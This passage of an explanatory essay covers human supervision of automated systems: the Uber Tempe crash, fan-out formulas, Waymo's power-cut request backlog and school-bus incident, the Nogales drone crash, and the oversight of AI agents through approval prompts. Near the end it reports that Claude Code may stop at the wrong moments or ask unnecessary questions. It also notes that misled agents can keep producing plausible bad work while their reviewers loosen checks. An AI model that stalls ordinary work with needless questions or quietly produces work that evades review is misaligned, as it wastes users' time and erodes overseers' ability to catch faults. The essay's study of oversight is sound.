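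The study adds two practical points to the older work. A workload limit derived for cars may not suit drones, and operators can receive information by touch when their eyes are busy. It provides little evidence about why people stop watching, because each watch lasted only seconds and a tone signalled when to pay attention. The scores are also self-ratings, which Wang and colleagues acknowledge may reflect confidence more than accurate knowledge. And the simulation supplied the vest with the location of every hazard. A real vest could signal only the hazards that the vehicle had detected, so it would not alert the operator to those the vehicle had missed, which are the ones a human needs to notice.

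### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's operator was at the controls in the driver's seat, not supervising remotely. But a camera was pointed at the operator's face, so the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives an unusually exact account of a supervisor's attention.

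The car was moving on public roads for 31.5 minutes, and the operator spent 34% of that time looking down at the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her phone account was streaming a television show for the whole trip. In the nearly three minutes before the crash she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds and came on the same stretch of road during an earlier lap, without incident.

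The last six seconds went like this:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | The software detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.9 | The car leaves a bend, and the pedestrian is where an attentive driver would normally look |
| 2.5 | Volvo's collision warning would have sounded, had it been on |
| 1.4 | Volvo's automatic brakes would have engaged, had they been on |
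| 1.2 | The software determines that a crash is imminent and holds off braking |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | She begins to steer |

The NTSB calculated from braking tests on that road that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond in time to prevent the collision.

The operator was supposed to be the last of several protections, but Uber had removed most of the others. Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to note unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person with a simplified tablet, which allowed it to run more cars. It also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. But in Volvo's simulations, which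 assumed perfect sensors, the factory system avoided the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three.

Uber's replacement was weaker. When the software detected an emergency that called for hard braking, it waited one second, both to avoid braking for false alarms and to let the operator take over. If braking could no longer prevent the crash, the software didn't brake hard to reduce the impact.

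Uber banned phones and could fire operators for using them. The camera in each car would have shown violations, but supervisors told investigators that they rarely reviewed the videos. The company said spot checks usually followed a report of a possible violation, and no colleague had reported this operator. She had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017, based on professionalism, collaboration and initiative. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at her footage before the crash.

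The agency named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. The contributing causes it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk, and weak state regulation. It described the operator's long periods of distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. That fits her history, since she had completed the route 73 times in self-driving mode. The vigilance decrement explains her distraction less well, because she set up the phone before the car left the garage and was already glancing at it before she reached a public road.

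About 19 minutes before the crash, the software alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. So at least that once, she could respond to an alarm even with a television show playing, but no alarm sounded for the pedestrian.

Remote operators see through cameras, over a link that adds delay, and cannot feel the car move, so two to four seconds would be even less use to them than to her. A company would therefore be unwise to give them her job of watching the vehicle in order to brake, and Waymo says it doesn't. The crash is directly relevant where a remote person does have that job.

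The company relied on a person to pay attention while removing the safeguards that would have covered for a lapse, and it collected evidence of whether that person was paying attention but didn't review it. Both problems also occur elsewhere, such as in an office where nobody reads the AI agents' logs.

### From volunteers to paid operators

Experiments on volunteers may not tell us much about people who supervise automated systems for a living. Unlike a student watching a dial, paid operators have training, a reputation to protect and responsibility for other people's lives. Their employers can also select people who are good at the job and dismiss those who aren't.

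But the experiments are also easier than the job because the signals come more often. An experimenter may present ten in half an hour, since fewer would leave little to measure. If the shop's agent goes wrong once in 30 days, its owner makes 90 checks for every fault, and a control-room operator might wait years for the emergency she is there to handle. If people look partly because they expect an event, the experiments probably overstate how well they keep watch at work.

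The evidence from real jobs is suggestive but hard to turn into a rate. Mackworth's laboratory work began with a suspicion about trained radar operators in the field. DiMatteo and colleagues cite an NTSB finding that inadequate attention played a major role in 31 of 37 serious US airline accidents between 1978 and 1990, even though airline pilots are about as well trained and motivated as supervisors get. The finding doesn't show how often inattention leads to an accident, because nobody counted the lapses on flights that landed safely.

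Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators using phones despite the threat of dismissal. It retrained nine and dismissed nine. The company mostly checked footage after a complaint, so the true number could have been much higher.

People doing paid work seem to lose accuracy over time, as laboratory subjects do, but the size of the loss doesn't seem to be the same, so a professional may not lose 10 percent of her accuracy in half an hour.

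### Keeping a watcher watching

The oldest suggestion is to shorten the watch. Mackworth's curve supports this, since much of the decline in detection comes in the first half hour. But the benefit is limited. Suppose a watcher catches 85% of faults at the start, 75% after half an hour and 70% after two hours, declining steadily in between. Over a two-hour watch she catches about 74% on average. If four people take half an hour each, the average is 80%, or roughly a fifth fewer misses. Rotation also creates a problem that this calculation ignores, because each newcomer starts out of the loop and has to work out what the system is doing.

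More frequent breaks don't help if the operator isn't watching from the start. Uber required a break after at most 4.5 hours of driving and recommended one every 2.5 hours. The operator in the Tempe crash had been driving for about 45 minutes, so even much stricter rules would have allowed her to be driving at the time.

Gaze monitoring addresses that case directly. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put the second person back in the car and installed a camera that chimed if the operator looked away from the road for several seconds. The camera also sent a report to the operator's supervisor. The NTSB concluded that these changes began to address the deficiencies. But Uber was by then testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour, so its record since the changes is a limited test of them.

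Cheaper monitoring systems infer attention from something easier to measure. When Cabrall and colleagues surveyed cars on the market in 2018, most manufacturers used the driver's hands on the wheel or the car's position in its lane, and only General Motors used a camera. Tesla's warnings escalated over 37 seconds, starting with a dashboard message, then beeping, and finally slowing the car with its hazard lights on. But drivers can hold the wheel without paying attention. The vigilance devices in train cabs, which require the driver to respond at intervals, have the same weakness.

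Any such monitor must also trade missed lapses against false alarms. Suppose it checks a remote operator once a minute through an eight-hour shift, and she is inattentive at 5% of the checks. If it catches 90% of her lapses and wrongly flags 10% of the other checks, it will sound about 22 justified alarms and 46 false ones, and she may well start to ignore the alarms. DiMatteo and colleagues argue that designers could accept many false alarms to miss fewer lapses, but only if they find an alarm that stays effective when people hear it often.

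A remote operator is in some ways easier to monitor than a driver, because she sits at a desk in front of screens whose positions the software knows. But a camera can only record where her eyes point, not what she has taken in. Zhou and colleagues had a similar problem when they recorded the gaze of people watching videos of two robots. They could not determine from eye tracking alone why someone's attention had moved, so they had the viewers review the recording and explain it.

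An employer can check more directly whether an operator is watching by inserting test events. Someone plants a harmless fault, such as a wrong date in a copy of the shop's log, and sees whether the operator catches it. The 1993 experiment indirectly supports this practice, since people kept catching the automation's failures when its reliability varied. Planted faults might work similarly by giving the operator a reason to expect something. That is an extrapolation, though, since a person may learn to spot the tests and still miss a kind of fault that nobody thought to plant.

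Tests would measure attention even if they didn't improve it. An owner who catches 15 of 20 planted faults has an estimated $p$ of 75%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. She can then calculate how long a real fault is likely to run instead of guessing. Uber had no comparable figure for any of its operators.

Whether extra work helps a supervisor seems to depend on what the work is about. Saxby's drivers did better in an emergency after half an hour of hard steering than after half an hour of supervising, and steering keeps a driver's eyes on the road, where the hazards are. Endsley and Kiris also found that people who kept more control recovered better. But Parasuraman and colleagues found that people monitored very well when they had nothing else to do and became complacent when they had other tasks. An unrelated task competes with monitoring, as Uber's tablet did slightly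 whenever an operator had to look down to log an event.

This suggests giving operators a share of the system's own work. If the shop owner personally answered one delivery query in 60, chosen at random, she would run into the new date format after about 60 wrong messages on average, compared with 240 under her present routine. She would also stay in practice, which would address Bainbridge's worry about operators losing their skills. The drawback is that she would have to return to her desk about once an hour, which she bought the agent to avoid.

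The most drastic remedy is to stop asking people to monitor. Cabrall and colleagues put it first among their six kinds of solution, but fewer than about 5% of the studies they surveyed recommended it. One exception is a 2018 study in which Banks and colleagues filmed people using Tesla's Autopilot on real roads and saw signs of complacency and excessive trust. They suggested that a person should either be driving or not be driving, with no supervisory role in between. Remote assistance follows this principle, but it depends on the car detecting that it needs help, and in the Tempe crash the software tracked the pedestrian for more than four seconds before it registered an emergency.

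## How many systems one person can supervise

If vehicles request help when they need it, a company doesn't have to pay someone to watch each one. One assistant can serve many vehicles, provided they don't need help too often, for too long, or all at once. A simple formula accounts for how often vehicles need help and how long it takes. It leaves out the timing of the requests, which caused problems for Waymo in San Francisco in December 2025.

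### Neglect time and fan-out

Neglect time is how long an operator can leave a system alone before its performance falls below an acceptable level. Fan-out is the number of systems one person can supervise at once. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, derived one from the other by asking how much of a person's time a single robot takes up. Suppose she spends an interaction time $IT$ putting the robot right, leaves it for its neglect time $NT$, and then comes back. The robot uses up this share of her time:

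$$\frac{IT}{IT + NT}.$$

The shares of all her robots can't add up to more than 1, so the most she can handle is

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{IT + NT}{IT} = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1.$$

If each system has a neglect time of 20 minutes and needs 2 minutes of interaction, an operator can supervise 11 systems. Ten run by themselves while she deals with the other. A person driving an ordinary car can neglect it for almost no time, so the formula correctly gives a fan-out of about 1.

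Neglect time depends on both the machine and its surroundings. A robot that stops at every obstacle will run longer in an open field than in a wood. Olsen and Goodrich also point out that an engineer can increase neglect time just by slowing the robot down, since it then takes longer to reach the next obstacle. A high fan-out therefore doesn't prove that a system is good, because eleven slow robots may get less done than four fast ones.

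Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) tested a close variant of the formula in a series of races. Eight people at a time competed for prize money by guiding simulated robots through mazes to find ten targets. Each had 18 robots, far more than anyone could use, and the experimenters counted how many were moving at a typical moment.

| Robot | Average number moving, 35% obstacles | Average number moving, 22% obstacles |
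|---|---|---|
| Stops at any obstacle | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Bounces off obstacles | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| Plans a path around nearby obstacles | 5.1 | 9.1 |

Smarter robots and emptier mazes both raised fan-out, as the formula predicts. The effort per robot was roughly constant across all six conditions, as expected with identical controls. This support is indirect, though, because Olsen and Wood calculated that effort from the formula they were testing. The pattern also did not hold when the robots were so fast that people could barely keep one going.

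Neglect time was also hard to measure in practice. The researchers first placed robots at random and timed how long each ran before it got stuck. This consistently overestimated how long people left the robots alone, because users redirected a robot early when they saw a dead end coming, or gave it shorter errands when they didn't trust it. A manufacturer's figure for how long its machine runs unaided may be too high for the same reasons.

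The formula also treats interaction time as fixed, but it tends to grow with the number of systems. Olsen and Goodrich divide it into choosing which robot to help, working out what that robot is doing, planning what it should do next, and giving the command. The first two steps take longer when there are more robots, and they think working out what a robot is doing probably limits fan-out the most. If each extra system added 12 seconds to every interaction in the example above, the fan-out would fall from 11 to 7.

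Software can take over some of the work of choosing which robot the operator attends to. It could show the robots in strict rotation, like a security guard's screen that cycles through the cameras, but then a fast intruder may get past. It could instead pick the robot that seems to need help most, which works only if it measures need well. Olsen and Goodrich give the example of a robot with a broken wheel, which the operator should abandon but which keeps returning to the top of the list because it never makes progress. In *Scaled Autonomy*, Swamy, Reddy and colleagues (2019) had software learn from an operator's choices among a few robots and then apply the same preferences to a larger fleet. In a study with 12 participants, this helped them with a simulated navigation task.

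### Waiting for the operator

A system that needs help doesn't get it at once. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the waiting time $WT$ to the formula:

$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1.$$

If each system in the example waits 3 minutes before the operator starts on its problem, each intervention takes 5 minutes instead of 2, and the number she can supervise falls from 11 to 5.

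A system waits like this mainly because the operator is busy with another one or hasn't noticed the problem. Cummings and Mitchell measured both kinds of delay by having 12 people, most of them cadets or serving officers, each supervise four simulated drones on a bombing mission. Unnoticed problems caused an average delay of 264 seconds, compared with 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in an easier session and 72% in a harder one.

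Including the waits lowered the predicted fan-out by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped. The drop was smallest when the computer fired the weapons automatically unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. People did badly with a version that highlighted future busy periods and suggested ways to avoid them, because they became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they overlooked drones in trouble. The percentages are rough because only three people used each version.

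The revised formula handles delays from unnoticed problems better than delays from queues. If the operator sits idle for three minutes because she hasn't noticed that a drone is in trouble, she has lost those minutes. But if a second drone waits while she helps the first, the formula already counts those minutes as interaction with the first drone, and adding them again understates her capacity. Cummings and Mitchell offer the result as a more conservative limit, not an exact prediction, which seems fair, since most of the waiting in their experiment came from unnoticed problems.

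Even without any waiting, the 11 systems in the original example would keep her busy every minute of her shift. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which people's performance got significantly worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time. Seven systems would keep her busy 64% of the time and eight would keep her busy 73% of the time, so seven is a more sensible limit.

### Requests that arrive together

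All these numbers are averages, and they assume that the systems need help at different times. If all 11 stop at once, the last one waits 20 minutes for help, although the day's average workload may look no different.

Chance alone causes some requests to bunch together, and a company can deal with that by sharing requests among many assistants. Waymo has 70 assistants for 3,000 cars. It keeps the rate of requests secret because, according to the Swedish trade site etn.se, it doesn't want competitors to know how mature its technology is, so this example uses invented figures. If each car sent one request an hour and each request took an assistant 30 seconds, there would be 25 hours of work every hour, and 25 of the 70 assistants, or 36%, would be busy at a typical moment.

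If requests for help from the cars are independent of one another, the number of busy assistants will vary around 25 with a standard deviation of about 5. Waymo's staffing is then generous, because the company would run out of assistants only if that number rose nine standard deviations above its average, which will effectively never happen.

But that calculation only works if cars need help independently of one another. Cars in the same city share the same weather, roads, mobile network and electricity supply, and they run the same software. When something confuses one of them, it may confuse hundreds, and sharing the requests among 70 people doesn't help if they are all busy for the same reason.

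### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the utility's customers there. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had about 1,000 robotaxis in San Francisco, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), though it isn't clear how many were on the road.

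Many of the Waymo cars stopped at junctions with their hazard lights blinking, some of them in the middle. One resident told Fortune he counted five at the junction outside his flat, where his Uber driver had to swerve through them to pick him up. Mayor Daniel Lurie said the city had heard that Waymo cars were blocking emergency vehicles, so he called the company's chief executive and asked for the cars to come off the road immediately. Waymo suspended the service on Saturday evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon. In between, tow-truck operators spent hours removing cars.

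Some experts first suspected that the cars had lost their mobile connection to the assistants. Three days later, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* gave a different explanation. The company's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but the cars sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The power cut also caused a "concentrated spike" in requests, which created a backlog, and the slow responses added to the congestion.

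Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars, and it says they worked well in smaller power cuts. It promised three changes:

- an update to the whole fleet that gives the cars information about regional power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions more decisively
- better emergency procedures, coordinated with the mayor's staff
- updated training for the police and fire crews who have to deal with its cars

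Koopman, speaking to Fortune, called this an "operational management failure", because Waymo couldn't cope with so many cars needing help at once. It didn't look to him like a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began, and he asked what would have happened in an earthquake, with thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

Missy Cummings, the engineer who added waiting time to the fan-out formula, now directs a robotics centre at George Mason University. She told Axios that a power cut in California is "not an edge case", because the state loses power all the time. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, she called for federal regulation of remote operations, including backup staff for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman want companies to need further permits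 once their fleets pass a certain size.

### A model of the backlog

A small model shows how quickly a backlog can form on a day that began normally. It keeps the 70 assistants, the 3,000 cars and the invented 30 seconds per request. In this scenario, whose figures are also invented, 1,000 of the cars are in an area where the traffic lights are out and ask for help after every 5 minutes of travel, while the other 2,000 still ask after every hour.

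The assistants can answer 140 requests a minute between them. With no waiting, the cars would make about 215. The queue therefore grows, but not forever, because a car that is standing in the queue isn't travelling and doesn't ask again. It settles at the average wait $W$, in minutes, at which the cars ask exactly as fast as the assistants can answer:

$$\frac{1000}{5 + W + 0.5} + \frac{2000}{60 + W + 0.5} = 140.$$

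The solution is about 3.7 minutes. At any moment, about 400 of the 1,000 affected cars are waiting, many of them presumably at junctions. About 115 cars in places where nothing is wrong are also waiting, because all the cars share the same assistants.

This is a flow estimate. It treats requests as a steady stream and ignores random variation, so it is only a guide to the size of the problem. Its main use is to compare possible remedies:

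| Change to the model | Average wait | Affected cars waiting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7 minutes | 400 |
| Each answer takes a minute | 16.6 minutes | 730 |
| 108 assistants instead of 70 | None | None |
| Affected cars ask after every 10 minutes | None | None |
| 420 affected cars leave the road | None | None |

The waits of "none" are slightly too low, because short queues will form by chance when assistants are nearly always busy. Doubling the time per answer from 30 seconds to a minute more than quadruples the wait, and the company would then need about 200 assistants to avoid a wait. Cummings's proposal of backup staff would work, but a company would have to guess in advance how hard the emergency's questions will be, and then find enough trained people at short notice.

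Having the cars send fewer requests is much cheaper, and it was the main change Waymo chose. It amounts to trusting the software with a decision that a person used to check. Whether that makes the cars less safe depends on how good those checks were. Koopman's remedy, suspending the service early, also does well in the model. Withdrawing 420 cars would be enough, at a time when about 400 are standing still anyway.

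Waymo's published figure raises doubt about whether there were simply too few assistants. If the cars had requested a 30-second check at every one of the 7,000 signals, the work would have taken 58 hours in total, or 50 minutes each for 70 people. Waymo says the cars request checks only occasionally, and according to etn.se a typical exchange lasts a few seconds. The 7,000 were successful crossings, so they exclude any car that got stuck and perhaps made repeated requests. Even so, the requests must have arrived very close together, taken unusually long to answer, or been open to only some of the staff. The last is quite possible, since Waymo assigns requests according to each assistant's qualifications.

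Another possibility is that the company handled the queue badly. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar who studies automated driving, speculated in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests could make delays grow well beyond what a shortage of staff would cause. He noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking others. An assistant who answers requests in the order they arrive may tell a car to go while the car in front of it is still waiting for an answer, so the first answer is wasted and the blocked car will probably need another. To clear the jam, someone has to treat the cars as a group and release the ones at the front first.

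### One person and a hundred robots

Treating machines as a group can raise fan-out far above the formula's usual range. Cummings and Mitchell list earlier simulations in which one person controlled up to 12 aircraft or eight ground vehicles. But in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) conclude that one person can.

The evidence comes from an exercise at Fort Campbell, a US Army base, in November 2021. A single commander wearing a virtual-reality headset directed a mixed swarm of small drones and ground robots through a mock town. The robots searched buildings, dealt with simulated enemies and bombs, and looked for a high-value target. The commander couldn't see them directly and relied on a three-dimensional map.

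The commander didn't steer the robots and usually didn't choose them. The team had written a mission plan beforehand, and the commander started each phase when the time seemed right. To add a task, the commander could point at a building and order surveillance. Software then picked nearby robots with suitable cameras, and each robot planned its own route. A drone with a low battery could swap with another, and one that had finished its task flew home automatically.

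The number can be so high because the fan-out formula counts the things a person has to attend to separately, and here those were mostly groups. A commander who can manage only five groups can direct 100 robots if each group has 20.

Sensors worn by the commander provided data for an estimate of workload every five seconds. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 3.2% exceeded the overload threshold, or about half an hour out of 17 hours. Adams and colleagues say that the estimates crossed the threshold frequently, but that the commanders still completed their missions.

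The result shows that experts can do this, but not that it is easy. There were only two commanders, and both had helped develop the system. The software that estimated workload had been trained on a different task, and it relied on a model for the visual part of the workload instead of measuring it. Other people changed the batteries and walked through the launch area to revive drones that the simulated enemy had disabled.

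The robots were also expendable, unlike robotaxis. Most cost between $750 and $3,900, and if one of 20 drones gets lost, the other 19 can still search the building. A commander can ignore a failed drone until the mission is over, but when a car stalls with a passenger inside and a fire engine behind it, the company has to respond right away. Each car therefore needs individual attention at some point, however well the company manages the group.

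### When a swarm does better alone

The fan-out formula assumes that a neglected system gets worse, but some swarms get better for a while, and an operator may need to let them settle before giving another command. Walker, Nunnally and colleagues (2012) introduced the term "neglect benevolence" for this in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Swarms in the Presence of Latency*.

Suppose a swarm of drones is spread over 80 metres, and each drone steers towards its neighbours, so the spread halves every minute. The operator wants to send them through a gap 10 metres wide. If she gives the order at once, most will miss the gap. After three minutes the swarm is 10 metres across and can get through. Waiting longer gains nothing, so the best time to intervene is at three minutes.

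*Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues, 2014) proved that neglect benevolence exists for a class of linear systems and gave an algorithm for calculating the best moment for an operator's input. It also noted that people have limited ability to judge that moment. *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms* (Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues, 2015) found that people can learn to come close, especially with a display that clearly shows how far the swarm has settled.

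How often an operator intervenes seems to matter, as well as when. *Levels of Automation for Human Influence of Robot Swarms* (Walker, Nunnally and colleagues, 2013) describes a search task in which some human direction helped the swarm when the space was full of obstacles and narrow passages, but beyond a certain point more direction made it perform worse. *Transparency's Influence on Human-Collective Interactions* (2020), which reviews this research, similarly reports that operators did best when they interfered little with a swarm that had reliable information and a lot with one whose information was wrong or incomplete.

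How a person gives commands can matter too. In *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026), people tried to herd 25 simulated agents into a pen. They penned an average of 20 when using a robot helper modelled on shepherding, compared with 10 by teleoperation.

These studies are an exception to the idea that more attention is always better, but they are little reason to leave a system unwatched. Someone has to judge when the swarm has settled and whether its information is any good, and an operator who isn't looking will get the timing right only by luck. The benefit of waiting also depends on the robots correcting one another. Robotaxis in a fleet don't do this, and neither does the shop owner's agent, which will keep misreading dates however long she leaves it.

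### One person and many AI agents

People who run several AI agents at once are in much the same position as Olsen and Wood's racers. Suppose a programmer's agents each work acceptably for 30 minutes and then need her to spend 10 minutes reading the result and giving new instructions. She can supervise four agents at once (her fan-out), and she completes six reviews an hour.

Suppose a new model does the same work in half the time. The neglect time falls to 15 minutes and her fan-out to 2.5. She still completes six reviews an hour, so she gets no more work done with the faster agents. Any agents she added would only wait for her. Once her attention is the bottleneck, she can get more done only by reviewing faster or by covering more good work in each review.

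She may be tempted to fake both, by reviewing faster but less carefully and by assuming that an agent's work stays good for longer than it does. Neglect time is hard to measure for an agent because nothing visible happens when it runs out. Olsen and Wood's simplest robots stopped when they hit an obstacle, so anyone could see that they needed help. An agent that has misunderstood its task may keep producing plausible work at full speed. Olsen and Goodrich describe a similar problem with a robot that appears to be approaching its target while heading into a dead end.

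If the programmer overestimates how long her agents can work alone, most of them can end up doing bad work. Say she believes they can work alone for two hours, when the true figure is still 30 minutes. The formula then gives a fan-out of 13. At 10 minutes per agent, she returns to each one every 130 minutes. In each round, an agent works well for 30 minutes, badly for 90, and then has her attention for 10. At a typical moment, nine of the 13 are doing bad work. Waymo had a queue that showed its assistants were overwhelmed, but she has no such warning because none of these agents has asked for anything.

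Agents can also fail together, like the cars or the 500 shops with the same supplier. Suppose the shop owner runs a chain, with one agent per shop. If each log takes her five minutes to check and the agents really can run for eight hours, then by the formula she can supervise 97 shops. If the supplier then changes its date format, all 97 agents go wrong on the same day. At half an hour per repair, the last shop waits 48 hours for its repair to start.

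After the first repair, though, she would know what was wrong with the other 96, and if she could change all their instructions at once, the whole job might take little more than half an hour. Waymo's fleet-wide update likewise settles one question for every car, so assistants don't have to answer it thousands of times. When many systems have the same problem, the operator needs to be able to recognize this and solve it once for all of them. But a mistake would also reach every system at once, so she should probably try the change on one shop first.

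## Approving actions and answering requests for help

An operator who has only one question to answer can still get it wrong. In January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus, as the law required, and then drove past it after a remote assistant gave a wrong answer.

### One question about a school bus

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas. Shortly before 8 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers to stop for such a bus, and an empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first to stop.

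Three other cars drove past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent its remote assistants the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car went past, and an assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo car then passed the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but nobody crashed.

Texas officials had already reported at least 19 illegal passes of school buses by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, according to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026). In December the company issued a recall to update the software of 3,067 cars. In this incident, though, the software correctly kept the car waiting until a person told it otherwise.

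The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked whether the assistant held a US driving licence, whether a slow connection had delivered an outdated picture, and why the car followed the advice. The NTSB's account partly answers the first two questions. The assistant was in Michigan, not the Philippines, where about half of Waymo's assistants work. The bus already had its lights on and its arms out when the car sent the question, so a picture half a second old would have shown much the same scene. The NTSB had not determined a cause when it published the account in March.

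Most requests for help go through four stages. Something triggers the request, a person receives some information, the person answers, and the machine acts on the answer. Any of these stages can go wrong.

### What triggers a request

Vehicles usually send a request when their software is unsure. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Senator Markey that a truck might send a request about an unusual road closure. May Mobility's vehicles can request a person's approval for a manoeuvre outside their pre-approved behaviour. Waymo's cars sometimes send requests even when they could proceed confidently, and Waymo claims in its letter that the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before anyone answers.

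This kind of trigger works only if the software detects that it might be wrong. The shop's agent would never request help with delivery dates, because it registers no uncertainty about how to read "05/06".

AI agents often ask a person to allow or refuse their next action because a rule requires it. These requests are called approval prompts. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to require approval for each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these prompts, which can require dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day.

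The approval rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. But many users had arranged to see fewer prompts. About 62% had at some point switched the checks off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are instructions to the computer's operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. About half of users had written rules to approve certain commands automatically, and many of these rules covered any program in a language such as Python, which is close to approving everything.

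Agents also stop when no rule requires it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to classify why Claude Code stopped in a sample of 500,000 turns. In 35% of cases it was offering the user a choice between approaches, in 13% clarifying a vague request, and in 11% seeking approval before acting. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. That suggests some awareness of its own uncertainty, but Anthropic warns that it may still stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

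### What the person sees

After answering a request, a Waymo assistant returns to a pool and waits for another, probably from a different car. The assistant in Michigan may therefore have first seen the bus after it had stopped and put out its arms.

A camera also shows only part of the scene, and passing vehicles can block its view. In Austin, three cars drove between the Waymo car and the bus and could have briefly hidden the stop arms. Flashing lights are dark part of the time, so a quick look can miss them. Either could explain the wrong answer, but this is speculation until the NTSB finishes its investigation.

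The wording of the question may not have helped, because it combined two questions, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. Someone who saw a school bus with no lights and someone who saw a delivery van would both answer "No". "Are any red lights flashing?" would at least direct the assistant's attention to the lights. Assistants also need an "I can't tell" option that keeps the car stopped.

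The text of an AI agent's command may not be enough to judge it. Anthropic gives the example of uploading code, which is routine if the destination is private and a leak if it is public. Anthropic improved its automated reviewer partly by giving it this information about the destination. A person who sees only the command has to remember it or look it up.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval and 3% of permission prompts, so they seem to examine plans more closely. A plan does give them more to disagree with, since a user may reject a safe plan because she prefers another design. But it also explains what the agent is trying to do. The shop owner would learn little from a line of code that sets a date format, whereas "I will read the supplier's dates with the month first" might well make her stop and check.

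### The wrong lever at Nogales

A person can know what needs doing and still send the wrong command. On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone patrolling the US border for Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) reports that its pilot had accidentally shut off the engine.

The control station had two nearly identical consoles. Normally the pilot flew the drone from one, and a border patrol agent worked its camera from the other. Both had a lever that looked the same but did different things:

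| Lever position | On the console flying the drone | On the camera console |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and stops the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Closes the iris |

The camera operator usually left the lever on the camera console in the middle position. When the pilot's console froze, the pilot transferred control to the camera console without using the checklist, which required pushing that lever forward first. Because the lever was still in the middle, the transfer cut off the fuel.

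The pilot noticed that the drone was losing height but didn't know why. The camera console's main view did not show engine data, and the alarm used the same tone for every fault. A technician heard it and thought that the satellite link had failed, according to the NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007). They thought that the second console had frozen too, so they switched off the ground transmitter to make the drone fly the route stored for a lost link. With its engine stopped, the drone sank too low for radio contact and came down within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB concluded that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had quickly worked out what was wrong.

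The pilot told investigators he had been in a hurry. He had flown an earlier Predator for 519 hours but this model for only 27, and the earlier model had no lever that needed to be matched between consoles. The agency had allowed him to fly only with an instructor in the control station, but the instructor was in a building across the tarmac. By the time the instructor arrived and saw that the controls were in the wrong position, it was too late to regain contact. The NTSB named both the skipped checklist and the instructor's absence in its finding of probable cause.

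One proposal after the crash was to block any transfer of control while the levers on the two consoles were in different positions. The NTSB couldn't assess it because the agency and the manufacturer had not released the details. In principle, this is a better safeguard than a checklist because it works even if the pilot is in a hurry.

A user who clicks "don't ask again" on an approval prompt may be thinking about the command in front of her, but she is also approving later commands she hasn't seen.

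### Advice or remote control

The car in Austin could have rejected the assistant's wrong answer, but checking it would have been much harder than checking a suggested route. Waymo gave Markey the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested route because it had spotted a cyclist about to cross its path. That car could check the suggestion with its own sensors, whereas the car in Austin had sent its question because it needed more information. After the assistant ruled out a school bus with active signals, the software presumably treated the bus as an ordinary stopped vehicle with a clear lane beside it.

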